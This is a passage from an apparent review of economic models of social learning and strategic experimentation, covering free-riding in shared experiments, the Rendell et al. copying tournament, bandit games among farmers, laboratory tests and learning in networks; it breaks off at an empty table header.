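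| Matches per average spell (μ) | Matches before the majority switches, in equilibrium | Equilibrium ε | Loss in equilibrium | Loss under the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 28% | 14% |
| 100 | 14 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 14% | 5% |
| 400 | 28 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 7% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 141 | 2 × 10⁻⁶² | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The paper's main result is that the equilibrium loss shrinks towards zero as changes become rarer relative to matches. Squintani and Välimäki describe this outcome as close to full optimality "in a qualitative sense". However, the equilibrium loss grows relative to the planner's, from about three times as large at μ = 100 to about 15 times as large at μ = 10,000.

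A player who learned entirely by herself could lose as little as the members of this large population. Suppose she tries the other action every W matches and each trial reveals which action is better. In an average spell, she loses about μ/W units on trials and another W/2 because she notices the change late. Her total loss is smallest when W = √(2μ), where it also equals √(2μ), or 14 units out of 100.

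The reason is much the same as in Rogers' model. In equilibrium, a player breaks even on average from an occasional trial. She would therefore earn the same if she tried the other action every 14 matches and discovered each change for herself, and those earnings would not depend on anyone else. Free-riding thus cancels the whole benefit of learning from others. The comparison assumes that the lone player can count her matches. If she remembered only the last one, as Squintani and Välimäki's players do, she would have to make her trials at random and would lose about 20 units.

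The formula for ε also applies only to enormous populations. If μ = 100, 10,000 players together would make only about one experiment every three spells. Most changes would then go unnoticed for a long time, so each player would have good reason to experiment more often than the formula implies. In smaller groups, each member's experiments matter more to her and to the others.

### A tournament for learning strategies

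Players in these models have very few rules to choose from. To compare a wider range, Rendell and colleagues (2010) held a computer tournament, modelled on Robert Axelrod's 1980s tournaments on cooperation, with a €10,000 prize. They reported it in *Why Copy Others?* and received 104 entries, which came from 16 countries according to the University of St Andrews' *The art of copying*.

Each simulation contained 100 agents and 100 possible acts. Payoffs followed an exponential distribution, so most were low and a few were high. In every round, an agent chose one of three moves. With Innovate, she learned the exact payoff of a random act she did not yet know. With Observe, she saw an act that another agent was performing and its payoff, both with some error. With Exploit, she performed an act she already knew. Only Exploit earned a payoff, so an agent gave up a round's earnings whenever she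 chose to learn.

Each act had a fixed probability per round of getting a new random payoff, independently of the other acts. In the main first-stage contests this probability was 1%, so a payoff lasted 100 rounds on average, twice the average agent's lifespan. Agents who earned more per round were more likely to leave offspring, who usually inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last 2,500 of 10,000 rounds. In the first stage, strategies competed in pairs. The ten best then competed together under 280 combinations of conditions, which varied the rate of change, the errors in copying and the number of agents an observer could see at once.

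The winner and the runner-up used Observe, the copying move, for at least 95% of their learning moves, although most theory had predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would do best. The successful strategies also spent little time learning. They exploited what they knew for long stretches and learned mostly just after payoffs had dropped.

The winning strategy, discountmachine, was the work of Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. It valued an act that it had last seen i rounds ago at

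w(1 − q)^i + m[1 − (1 − q)^i],

where w is the payoff it remembered, m is its estimate of the average payoff of all acts, and q is its estimate of the probability of change per round. This has the same form as the farmer's belief about her seed, which decays towards 1/2 as her news gets older. For example, if an act paid 5 when last seen, the average is 1 and q is 0.01, the act is worth about 4.3 after 20 rounds and 2.5 after 100. The runner-up used the same expression. Only discountmachine also compared the future payoffs it could expect from learning now with those from exploiting now.

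When the organisers rewrote discountmachine so that it could learn only through Innovate, it came last among the ten finalists. In direct contests between the two versions, the rewritten one could establish itself only if each payoff had at least a 50% probability of changing per round.

Copying did so well because agents tend to perform the best act they know, which unintentionally filters the acts that others can see. If payoffs average 1, Innovate finds an act worth 1 on average, while the better of two random acts averages 1.5 and the best of five about 2.3. An agent who copies someone with even a small repertoire can therefore expect a better act than she would find by herself. This advantage outweighed a serious drawback, as 53% of Observe moves in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because she already knew the act she saw. When Rendell and colleagues removed the filter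 in further simulations, strategies that relied on copying did poorly.

The filter can only select from acts that someone has discovered. In the tournament, some new acts came from other strategies that innovated, and some came from mistakes. In 5% of first-stage observations, the agent learned a random act instead of the one she had watched, but with the watched act's payoff attached to it. She might then perform the random act because she believed it was good. Such a mistake has much the same effect as a tremble, a rare mistake in which an agent takes an action she did not intend, and it produces exploration that no agent chose to do.

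Without copying errors, populations made up only of pure copiers could not keep their payoffs high. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, report that without these errors, average payoffs were lower when populations relied more on copying. Yet the strategy discountmachine still won without copying errors when other strategies were present to innovate.

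Success in the tournament was therefore a poor guide to what is good for a population. Higher-ranked strategies tended to earn their agents less when everyone used them, and some lower-ranked strategies earned more on their own than the full mixture of strategies did. Strategies that combined copying with innovation produced information that pure copiers used to displace them. This outcome is in one way worse than Rogers', where copiers and learners coexist and the average only fails to rise.

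Copying did help populations adapt in one respect. In the later simulations, populations that copied more knew more acts and kept that knowledge longer, although they performed fewer different acts at any one time. When the payoff of a favourite act fell, agents could switch to another act they knew. They noticed the fall at once because they saw an act's current payoff every time they played Exploit.

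Squintani and Välimäki's players have neither advantage. After the state changes, nearly everyone still performs the action that used to be better, so copying passes on the wrong action, and a draw gives no sign of the change. Players know about the other action, but they can't find out that it has become better unless someone tries it.

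## Free-riding on shared experiments when the state is fixed

In a small group, unlike in a large population, each member has to consider how her experiments will affect what the others do next. The basic theory of small groups assumes that the hidden state never changes and that all members immediately see one another's actions and payoffs.

Bolton and Harris found that another effect, which they called the encouragement effect, works against free-riding in these groups. If a member experiments today and the result is promising, the others may become optimistic enough to experiment tomorrow, and she will then learn from their trials too. The prospect of getting their results sooner gives her a reason to experiment now. In Bolton and Harris's model, the payoff from the uncertain option fluctuates continuously around an unknown average, so evidence arrives in tiny pieces, some good and some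 bad, and no single piece is conclusive.

### When to give up on a new crop

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) replaced this gradual evidence with a single decisive success, which makes the game much easier to solve. Its examples are health authorities trying a new drug and oil companies exploring a new site, but the model also fits a group of farmers. Each farmer can grow an old crop, which yields s per season, or a new crop, which is either good on every farm or bad on every farm. The farmers don't know which. A good crop produces large harvests at random moments, at a rate of ν per season on each farm that grows it, and its average yield g is higher than s. A bad crop yields nothing, so the first large harvest on any farm proves that the new crop is good, and all the farmers then switch to it permanently.

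Let p be the farmers' shared belief that the new crop is good. Each season that K farmers grow it without success multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(−Kν). A myopic farmer compares the new crop's expected yield, pg, with the alternative's, s, and stops growing the new crop when p falls to s/g.

A forward-looking farmer on her own, who discounts the future at rate r, continues for longer. Suppose she grows the new crop for one more short moment dt and goes back to the old one if nothing happens. This costs her (s − pg)dt in expected yield. With probability pν dt she has a success, which raises her yield by g − s in every later season, a gain worth (g − s)/r today. She breaks even when

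s − pg = pν(g − s)/r, or p = rs/[rg + ν(g − s)].

Only one more trial matters here, because at this belief she would stop if it failed. A planner in charge of N farmers multiplies the gain on the right by N, since one success benefits them all, and therefore stops at the belief rs/[rg + Nν(g − s)].

The table below shows the results for s = 1, g = 2, r = ν = 0.1 and an initial belief of 1/2. A farm-season is one farmer growing the new crop for one season.

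| Decision-maker | Belief at which trials stop | Farm-seasons of trials without success | Chance of giving up on a good crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic farmer | 1/2 | 0 | 100% |
| Forward-looking farmer alone | 1/3 | 6.9 | 50% |
| Planner for ten farmers | 1/12 | 24 | 9% |

The planner has all ten farmers grow the new crop at once, so they complete the 24 farm-seasons in less than two and a half seasons.

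### Why ten farmers stop where one would

Keller and colleagues ask what the farmers do when each acts in her own interest. Their answer is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each farmer's action depends only on the current shared belief and is, at every belief, her best response to the others' plans. Actions in earlier seasons matter only through their effect on that belief.

No such equilibrium matches the planner's solution. At a belief of 1/12, growing the new crop costs a farmer 5/6 of a unit per season and gives each of the ten farmers an expected benefit of 1/12. The planner counts all ten benefits, which together equal the cost, but the farmer counts only her own, which is a tenth of it.

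Her trials cannot lead others to experiment in a way that helps her here, so there is no encouragement effect to keep her experimenting below 1/3. If she fails, the others become more pessimistic. If she succeeds, they all adopt the new crop, but she already knows that it is good and has nothing to learn from them. The last farmer still experimenting is therefore in the same position as a farmer with no neighbours, and stops at 1/3. The group completes only 6.9 farm-seasons of trials, however many farmers it has, and still gives up on a good crop half the time.

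Free-riding also slows the trials down. Suppose the farmers can divide their land between the crops and all follow the same strategy. By Keller and colleagues' formula, each of the ten farmers plants only 1.5% of her land with the new crop at a belief of 0.4. Together they plant the equivalent of about 15% of one farm, while a farmer on her own would plant her whole farm. As the belief approaches 1/3, these shares shrink so quickly that the belief never reaches it.

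The farmers gain almost nothing from sharing their results. At a belief of 0.4, a lone farmer's prospects are worth a steady 1.025 units per season, compared with 1.027 for each farmer in the group of ten. The planner could raise the value for each farmer in the group to 1.247.

### Taking turns

The farmers do better if, at any given belief, each grows only one of the two crops and they share out the trials. Keller and colleagues prove that no Markov perfect equilibrium has every farmer using a simple cut-off, growing the new crop above a certain belief and the old one below it.

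An example with two farmers, A and B, shows why. They cannot both use the same cut-off, because just above it each would rather leave the trials to the other. Suppose B has the lower cut-off, so that over some range of beliefs she experiments while A free-rides. A gets the same information without giving up the safe yield, so she expects to do better than B. Her gain over the safe yield comes entirely from information, and as the belief rises, that gain becomes large enough that she would run a trial herself, whatever B did. At that belief B is not yet willing to join in, so she lets A experiment alone. B therefore grows the new crop at low beliefs, stops at somewhat higher ones and starts again at still higher ones, which is not a cut-off strategy.

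For the numbers above, in the most unequal equilibrium of this kind, both farmers grow the new crop when the belief is above 0.46. Only A grows it between 0.44 and 0.46, and only B grows it between 1/3 and 0.44. Below 1/3, neither does.

If the farmers swap roles more often and share the cost more evenly, they keep experimenting together down to lower beliefs. They still stop when the belief falls to 1/3, but they reach that point sooner, and their average payoff rises. Even the most unequal equilibrium gives a higher average payoff than the divided-land equilibrium at every belief where farmers in the latter grow both crops.

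Keller and colleagues also construct equilibria in which the farmers take infinitely many ever-shorter turns experimenting. Nobody has a last turn, and the trials can continue almost down to the planner's cut-off. A farmer who skips her turn leaves the belief too high for the next farmer's turn to begin, so she loses the benefit of all the later turns. But only one farmer experiments at a time in this phase, so learning is much slower than the planner would like. These equilibria also depend on continuous time and disappear if farmers can change crops only at fixed intervals, however short.

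### When one success is not proof

The encouragement effect returns if a bad crop can also produce an occasional large harvest. A success then makes the other farmers more optimistic without proving that the crop is good, so the farmer who had it can still learn from their trials. *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2009) shows that in every Markov perfect equilibrium of this version, at least one farmer keeps experimenting at beliefs where a lone farmer would have given up.

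The effect can be modest. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) gives a five-player example in which a lone player would stop experimenting at a belief of 0.45 and a planner at 0.27. In the symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, the players stop at 0.40 and experiment fully only above 0.53.

The encouragement effect also depends on impatience, because the player's gain is seeing the others' results sooner. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020), players do not discount the future, and they free-ride without any encouragement effect.

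### Threatening to stop

Hörner and colleagues argue that much of this inefficiency comes from the equilibrium concept. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, players' actions depend only on the belief, so they cannot punish someone for free-riding. Suppose instead that everyone agrees to experiment until the belief falls to the planner's cut-off, and that if anyone stops early, all the others stop too. A player tempted to stop must then weigh the payoff she gives up by experimenting against the information from everyone's trials, which is the same comparison the planner makes.

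The threat has to be credible and take effect before the trials would have ended anyway. Both conditions hold when evidence arrives continuously in small pieces, as in Bolton and Harris's model. Good news is then always likely, but it raises the belief only slightly, to a level where nobody wants to experiment alone. Hörner and colleagues prove that in this case the players can get as close as they like to the planner's solution if they can revise their actions often enough. In the example with five players, they could keep experimenting until the belief falls to 0.27. The proof covers one way of dividing time into short intervals, and Hörner and colleagues warn that other ways might give different results.

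In Keller and colleagues' model, where one success is decisive, the threat doesn't deter a farmer from stopping a moment before the others plan to. If nobody has a success in that moment, the others will stop anyway, and if somebody does, the new crop is clearly better and everyone will grow it, whatever they threatened. Experimentation in the best equilibrium therefore still ends at the lone farmer's cut-off, but all the farmers experiment at full speed until then. For the ten farmers at a belief of 0.4, this raises the value of each one's prospects from 1.027 to 1.091, still well short of the planner's 1.247. The choice of equilibrium concept explains the whole shortfall when evidence is gradual, but less than a third of it in this example.

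### A test in the laboratory

In the best equilibrium with decisive successes, each player uses the same cut-off as she would alone. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, someone free-rides above that cut-off and players swap roles. Hoelzemann and Klein had 100 subjects in Sydney play in groups of two or three to test which pattern people follow.

The safe option paid 10 points per second. The risky one had a 50% chance of being good. If good, it paid 2,500 points at random moments, on average once every 100 seconds of use. Games ended at random after two minutes on average, which had the same effect as discounting. With these numbers, the cut-off is 0.40 for a myopic player and 0.23 for a lone forward-looking one. For a planner, it is 0.10 with two players and 0.05 with three.

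All subjects could see their partners' choices and payoffs. In half of the groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, so partners' results were informative. In the other half, chance determined its quality separately for each player, so partners' results were uninformative. Each group played six games, with the same random draws in both treatments. The free-riding range in the table runs from a belief of 0.23 to about 0.35. A lone player should experiment throughout this range, but in any Markov perfect equilibrium at least one player does not.

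| | Pairs, shared quality | Pairs, separate quality | Threes, shared quality | Threes, separate quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the risky option in the free-riding range | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Cases in which a subject followed a simple cut-off | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time before the first success with exactly one experimenter | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches per player and game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
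| Average payoff in points | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

Subjects who could learn from their partners experimented less and still earned more, although the difference in earnings was only marginally significant for pairs. They switched in and out of experimenting, often leaving one person to experiment alone. Hoelzemann and Klein conclude that the subjects were not playing the best equilibrium and that their behaviour looked more like the turn-taking of Markov perfect equilibria.

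The evidence for deliberate free-riding is weaker than the table suggests. With shared quality, subjects also experimented less at higher beliefs, where every player should have used the risky option whatever the others did. At those beliefs, pairs used it 68% of the time, compared with 90% when quality was separate. Experimentation fell significantly more in the free-riding range than at higher beliefs among pairs, but not among groups of three. Subjects also had little incentive to find the best equilibrium. For pairs, its expected payoff at the start of the game was about 1,699 points, only about ten more than that of a Markov perfect equilibrium.

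In the few games where beliefs fell below the lone player's cut-off, subjects whose risky options had separate qualities still used them 66% to 76% of the time, though in theory they should have stopped. Subjects whose risky options shared the same quality used them less, so there was no sign of an encouragement effect, and the theory predicts none in this game.

### When players keep their results private

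People can often see what others are trying but not how well it works. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) studies two players who take turns choosing and see each other's choices but not the outcomes. If outcomes were public, the two together would make exactly as many unsuccessful trials as one player would alone. When outcomes are private, they make at least as many, and may make more than a planner would want.

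Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial costs 1 and that, if the new option is good, each trial has an even chance of a success that pays 4. Each player values the next round's payoffs at half of this round's. A success proves that the option is good, and using it in all later rounds is then worth 1 to the player today. If a lone player believes the option is good with probability p, a trial is therefore worth p × 1/2 × (4 + 1) = 2.5p to her, and she stops experimenting when p falls below 0.40. A planner also counts the other player's later gains and stops below 0.31.

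The initial belief is 0.46. Player A tries the option and fails. If player B saw this, her belief would fall to 0.30 and she would not try the option. The planner would also stop after this one trial.

If the result is private, B sees only that A tried the option, which A would have done in any case, so her belief stays at 0.46. She knows that A will try again only if the first trial succeeded, so she will soon learn the result. Her own trial is therefore less informative, but it is still worth 2.25 × 0.46 = 1.035, slightly more than it costs, so she goes ahead. The players make two trials, whereas the planner would have made only one.

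More generally, while both players keep trying regardless of their results, each learns only from her own failures, so they can make up to twice as many unsuccessful trials as the planner would. Renault and colleagues prove that the players never exceed this limit and make at most two fewer unsuccessful trials than the planner would. Both limits apply to equilibria in which players do not randomise and a player's return to the safe option reveals that her trials have failed.

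The lower limit comes from a new kind of encouragement. A player who has failed can try the option again, and the other player may take this as a sign of success and try it too. If the other player then keeps using the option, the first player learns that it is good. She benefits from two trials while making only one of them herself. In the example, this bluff would be worthwhile at beliefs down to 0.38, slightly below the lone player's cut-off of 0.40. A plan in which both players stop at a belief above 0.38 therefore cannot be an equilibrium, because one of them could gain by bluffing.

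The revised version, *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (2026), shows that equilibria of this kind may not exist when players are very patient. The paper's results also require players to choose in discrete rounds. If players could switch between options instantly, they could share what they had observed through a code of rapid switches, without losing any payoff.

In an earlier paper also called *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack let the players talk freely. If results are public, the players still stop at the lone player's cut-off, even with a mediator to coordinate them. If results are private, they can sometimes achieve the planner's outcome. A player who has had a success has no reason to lie about it, so the two players can agree to delay reporting their results.

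## Groups experimenting with an option whose quality changes

When a new crop's quality is fixed, farmers who have all given it up never return to it, because their belief about its quality stops changing once nobody grows it. If quality can change, their belief keeps changing too, and they may start growing the crop again without having seen a new harvest. Khromenkova (2018), in *Essays in Microeconomic Theory*, worked out what a group does in this case.

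In her model, each of I farmers divides their land between an old crop and a new one. The new crop is either good on every farm or bad on every farm. A farm planted entirely with the new crop yields on average g more units per period than one planted with the old crop if the new crop is good, and b fewer if it is bad. The new crop's quality is redrawn at rate λ (Khromenkova writes φ), and each redraw makes it good with probability π, whatever it was before. Every farmer sees every harvest immediately, so the network is complete, with a link between every pair of farmers.

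The farmers learn either from good news, an occasional bumper harvest that only a good crop produces, or from bad news, an occasional disaster that only a bad crop produces. Either event reveals the crop's present quality, but not how long it will last. One unit of time is the average wait for such an event on one farm.

A myopic farmer grows the new crop when her belief p that it is good is above b/(g + b), the myopic cut-off.

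### Where the belief comes to rest

Suppose that the farmers learn from good news and have X farms' worth of land in the new crop. Over a short time dt, a good crop would produce a bumper harvest with probability X dt. If none comes, Bayes' rule lowers the belief from p to p(1 − X dt)/(1 − pX dt), a fall of about Xp(1 − p)dt. A redraw, which has probability λ dt, would reset the belief to π and so change it by π − p. Adding the two effects gives

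dp/dt = λ(π − p) − Xp(1 − p).

If nobody grows the crop, only the first term remains, and the belief drifts towards π. If some farmers do grow it, their disappointing harvests hold the belief below π. It comes to rest where the two terms cancel, at

[X + λ − √((X + λ)² − 4Xλπ)] / (2X).

For λ = π = 0.5, this resting belief is 0.19 if one farm grows the crop, 0.11 if two do and 0.02 if ten do. A bumper harvest raises the belief to 1, and the belief then falls towards its resting value until the next bumper harvest. However long the farmers go without one, they never become certain that the crop is bad, because it might have just become good.

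### When a planner keeps going and when she gives up

A planner puts all the land into the new crop when her belief is above a cut-off, and none when it is below. The long-run outcome depends on where the cut-off lies relative to π and to the resting belief when all farms grow the crop.

If her cut-off is below that resting belief, the farmers always end up growing the new crop on all their land. Even if they start out too pessimistic to grow it, their belief drifts up past the cut-off, and no run of poor harvests can bring it back below.

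If the cut-off lies between the resting belief and π, poor harvests bring the belief down to the cut-off. The belief would then rise if no one grew the new crop and fall further if every farm did. The planner therefore keeps just enough land in the new crop to hold the belief at the cut-off until the next bumper harvest. The land required is equivalent to λ(π − p)/[p(1 − p)] farms.

If the cut-off is above π, the farmers eventually stop growing the crop permanently. Their belief drifts towards π, which is too low for them to start again, and no news can raise it because nobody is growing the crop. The crop may become good many times afterwards without anyone finding out. In the earlier example of two seeds, the expected loss from a trial shrank to zero as news got older, so a forward-looking farmer always experimented again. Here an expected loss remains if, for example, π is 1/2 and a bad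 crop loses more than a good one gains.

The table gives the dividing lines for λ = π = 0.5 and a discount rate r of 0.1, calculated from Khromenkova's formulas.

| Farmers | Planner acts myopically if the myopic cut-off is below | Planner eventually gives up for good if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

With two farmers, the planner permanently stops trials only if a bad crop loses about three times what a good one gains. With ten farmers, the loss would have to be nearly nine times the gain. A larger group learns faster, so trials remain worthwhile at worse odds.

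### Why patience can make no difference

If the resting belief with all farms growing the crop is above the myopic cut-off, the myopic cut-off is best for the planner, however patient she is. This holds even though a patient planner cares about later harvests and one farmer's result informs everyone.

A short calculation shows why. Let m be the myopic cut-off, and suppose the belief is below it by a small amount δ and rising. If nobody grows the crop, the belief will reach m after a wait of about δ/[λ(π − m)]. Growing it on all I farms for a moment dt costs I(g + b)δ dt. With probability Im dt, this produces a bumper harvest, and all the farmers can start at once instead of waiting, which gains them Ig × δ/[λ(π − m)]. If there is no bumper harvest, they start slightly later than they would have, but this costs them almost nothing because the crop just breaks even at m. Since g/(g + b) is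 1 − m, the gain exceeds the cost only if

Im(1 − m) > λ(π − m).

The left side is the speed at which poor harvests lower the belief when every farm grows the crop, and the right side is the speed at which possible redraws raise it. A trial just below m is therefore worthwhile only if m is above the resting belief. The discount rate drops out because the trial only starts the farmers a moment earlier than they would have started anyway. Once they have started, no run of poor harvests would make them stop, so they have no later decision to improve.

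Myopia occurs when redraws are frequent, there are few farmers to learn from, or a good crop gains far more than a bad one loses. In the limiting case π = 1, where the first redraw makes the crop good permanently, the condition for myopia is that m is below λ/I.

### What the farmers do on their own

Khromenkova looks for a symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, in which all farmers follow the same plan. A farmer deciding for herself counts only her own chance of a bumper harvest and her own gain from it, so her condition does not include the factor I that appears in the condition above. She acts myopically whenever she would do so if she were farming alone, even if a planner would want the group to experiment.

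This example uses g = 5, b = 1, λ = π = 0.5 and r = 0.1. The myopic cut-off is 0.17, just below the resting belief of 0.19 for one farm. The next table compares the planner's solution with the equilibrium. Payoffs are constant amounts per farmer per period, starting from a belief of 1/2.

| Farmers | Planner's cut-off | Farms' worth of new crop after long disappointment: planner | The same: equilibrium | Payoff: planner | Payoff: equilibrium |
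|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.18 | 2.00 |

After a long run of poor harvests, ten farmers together plant barely more of the new crop than one farmer would alone. They also gain nothing from one another's results. In equilibrium, their belief about the new crop never stays below the myopic cut-off, so each farmer would earn just as much by always planting it on all her land, which she could do without any news. The planner's advantage is modest in this example because the new crop has a high expected payoff. Farmers who always knew its quality would earn 2.5.

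If the myopic cut-off is above the resting belief for one farm, farmers do experiment in equilibrium, but too little. Take π = 1, as when a lasting change in climate will sooner or later make a heat-tolerant crop the better one. With good news and λ/I below the myopic cut-off, the planner's cut-off is

p* = [b(r − λ) + √(b²(λ − r)² + 4bλ(br + g(I + r)))] / [2(br + g(I + r))].

The planner's cut-off falls as the group grows and rises as redraws become more frequent. For two farmers with g = 1, b = 4, λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the myopic cut-off is 0.80 and the planner's is 0.63. In equilibrium, each farmer experiments on all her land only when the belief is above 0.79, on a shrinking share as it falls below that, and stops at 0.74. A lone farmer would stop at the same point, as in the fixed-state game of Keller and colleagues, but here stopping is temporary because the belief starts to rise again.

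Under good news, the equilibrium matches the planner's solution only when the planner is also myopic. Khromenkova proves that the symmetric equilibrium exists and is essentially unique when π = 1. For lower values of π, she derives the form it must take and finds numerically that it exists, but does not prove existence in general. She proves her results for the planner for every π. She does not study equilibria in which farmers take turns, although turn-taking raised average payoffs in the fixed-state game.

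### Learning from disasters

With bad news, each quiet period makes the farmers more optimistic, so the second term in the belief equation changes sign:

dp/dt = λ(π − p) + Xp(1 − p).

The belief now settles above π. For λ = π = 0.5, it settles at 0.81 when one farm grows the crop and at 0.89 when two do. After a disaster, the belief falls to 0 and then rises back towards π.

Farmers now gain nothing by looking ahead when the myopic cut-off is above the resting belief with all farms growing the crop. Suppose their belief has just fallen below the cut-off and they carry on growing it. A disaster would make them stop, and even without one their belief would keep falling, because possible redraws lower it faster than quiet periods raise it. Neither result can make the crop look profitable again, so carrying on would only lose them money.

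If the myopic cut-off is lower than this resting belief, the planner keeps growing the crop at a loss for a while. What she does after a disaster depends on whether the myopic cut-off is above or below

π(I + r + λ)/(πI + r + λ),

which is 0.81 for two farmers with λ = π = 0.5 and r = 0.1. Above this value she gives up for good at the first disaster. Below it she only pauses. For example, if g = b = 1, her cut-off is 0.29, and two farmers under her direction return to the crop about 1.8 periods after a disaster. A forward-looking farmer on her own would wait about 2.4 periods. A myopic farmer would never return, since her belief climbs towards 1/2 without ever reaching it.

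### When nobody can leave it to the others

Under bad news, the farmers can match the planner's solution even when it involves experimenting. Suppose that a redraw always makes the crop bad (π = 0), as when a pest sooner or later overcomes a crop's resistance. Let g = 3, b = 7, λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1. The myopic cut-off is 0.70, and a lone farmer would stop there. For two farmers, the planner's cut-off is

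b(r + λ)/[br + g(I + r)] = 4.2/7 = 0.60.

At a belief of 0.65, growing the crop loses each farmer 0.5 units per period on average. If both carry on and have no disaster, their belief rises towards 0.75, where the crop gains them 0.5. If only one carries on, the belief falls even without a disaster, so neither can stop and rely on the other's harvests to raise it. Both therefore grow the crop at beliefs down to 0.60, as the planner would want, and having a neighbour makes each experiment more than she would alone.

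Khromenkova states that this symmetric equilibrium is essentially unique, but her derivation requires a farmer's expected payoff to change continuously with the belief at the cut-off. Without that requirement, it also seems to be an equilibrium for both farmers to stop at 0.70. If each expects the other to stop there, neither can raise the belief by continuing alone, so both do best to stop. The farmers would then need some way to agree on the better plan.

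This kind of efficiency is also mostly a feature of small groups. For π = 0, it requires the myopic cut-off to lie between

(I − 1 − λ)(I + r)/[(I − 1)(I + r) − λ] and 1 − λ/I.

With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, this range runs from 0.66 to 0.75 for two farmers, but only from 0.9497 to 0.9500 for ten. In a large group, the others can usually keep the belief rising without any one farmer's help, so free-riding returns. It also returns in a pair if the crop is attractive enough for one farm's quiet harvests to keep the belief rising. With g = 1 and b = 0.7, for example, the planner would continue down to a belief of 0.19, while each of the two farmers cuts back below 0.27 and stops at 0.20.

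Khromenkova proves existence and essential uniqueness under bad news for π = 0, with the same continuity requirement. As with good news, her evidence for existence at other values of π is numerical. All her results assume that a single bumper harvest or disaster reveals the crop's current quality. She suspects that gradual, noisy evidence would give similar results, because a strong enough drift would still determine which way the belief moves, but she has not solved that case.

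### Rival sellers and options that improve with use

The farmers affect one another only through information, whereas competing firms also take each other's customers. In *Price Dispersion and Learning in a Dynamic Differentiated-Goods Duopoly*, Keller and Rady (2003) studied two firms that have to estimate from their sales how strongly customers react to a difference between the two sellers' prices. This sensitivity changes over time.

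If both sellers charge the same price, customers have no price difference to react to. The sellers learn more the further apart their prices are, so experimenting takes both of them, whereas a farmer can run a trial alone and a monopolist can choose an informative price alone. In equilibrium, price differences come and go in cycles. This fits with sellers having little reason to keep their prices apart just after learning how customers behave, and more reason once that knowledge is out of date.

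Keller and Rady find that the sellers can earn more by coordinating their prices. One likely reason is that two sellers who vary their prices independently will sometimes choose similar prices and learn little. Coordination need not hurt consumers, provided they are impatient enough.

In both models, the state changes at the same rate whatever the players do. Vasama's (2016) *Unraveling of cooperation in dynamic collaboration* considers partners whose costly effort both improves a risky technology and reveals its current state. Farmers who breed a new seed while testing it are in a similar position. Each has two reasons to leave the work to others, because she would still get the better seed and still learn how good it is.

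The partners make too little effort in total and eventually get trapped at the low level. Khromenkova's farmers can stop and wait for a redraw to improve the crop, but partners who stop also give up the improvements their own work would have brought. Higher effort by some partners can encourage higher effort by others, so expectations matter too. Vasama finds several symmetric equilibria, so otherwise identical groups may behave differently.

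A single agent's problem can remain tractable when her uncertain option gets better with use and worse without it. Fryer and Harms, in work cited by Khromenkova, showed that a Gittins index still describes her best strategy, even though the option changes while idle. With several partners, each one's best effort also depends on what she expects the others to do.

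## How links between agents change the incentive to experiment

In a complete network, every farmer sees every harvest immediately. Real farmers see a few neighbours' fields and hear about the others later, if at all. Missing links slow the spread of information, but they also give farmers a reason to experiment themselves. Theorists understand this tradeoff best when the hidden state never changes.

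### A few farmers watched by everyone

*Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998) studies myopic agents who update their beliefs from their own and their neighbours' results, but infer nothing from their neighbours' choices. If a chain of observation leads from each agent to every other, all of them earn the same payoff in the long run, because an agent who kept seeing a neighbour do better with another action would eventually switch to it. However, they may all settle on the worse action.

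An example from Bala and Goyal (1996), an earlier version of the paper, shows how. The probabilities used here are invented. Infinitely many farmers live along a line. An old crop gives a good harvest 50% of the time. A new crop gives one 60% of the time if it is better than the old crop and 40% of the time if it is worse. Every farmer thinks there is a 65% chance that the new crop is better, so they all plant it. Each farmer sees her own harvest, those of her two neighbors, and those of five farmers whom everybody watches, the "royal family".

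Suppose the new crop is better, but all five royals have a poor first harvest. The chance of this is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. About 60% of the farmers still have a good harvest from the new crop, but each farmer sees at least five poor harvests and at most three good ones. Each poor harvest multiplies her odds that the new crop is better by 2/3 and each good one by 3/2, so her belief falls to 0.45 or lower. Everyone goes back to the old crop, and because its harvests carry no information about the new one, nobody plants the new crop again.

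The farmers would almost surely settle on the better crop without the royal family, so the extra links to the royals make them worse off. Farmers with no neighbours in common have independent luck, and each has some chance of never seeing enough poor harvests to give up. With infinitely many farmers, at least one will persist, and her success will spread along the line.

Choi, Goyal and colleagues, in *Learning in Networks*, tested three kinds of large network in the laboratory and found that the royal family network was more likely to sustain a wrong consensus. Their subjects received private hints and saw one another's guesses, but could not experiment. The result supports the idea that a few visible people can mislead everyone, but the study didn't test whether they can stop others from experimenting.

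### Learning faster or more precisely

How much forward-looking farmers experiment depends on how soon they expect news from others. In *Learning faster or more precisely?*, Wuggenig (2014), who later published as Salish, compares a complete network with a ring and a star, in which one central agent is linked to all the others, who have no other links. Agents divide their effort between a safe and a risky option for two periods, then only pass on news, which travels one link per period. As in the game of Keller and colleagues, one success proves that the risky option is good.

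The table applies the model to 12 agents with an initial belief of 0.35. The risky option yields an average of 1 per period if it is good and −1 if it is bad, while the safe option yields 0. Full effort on a good risky option succeeds with probability 0.2 per period. Agents discount future payoffs by a factor of 0.9 per period.

| Network | Effort per agent in the first period | Total effort | Chance of missing a good option | Expected payoff per agent |
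|---|---|---|---|---|
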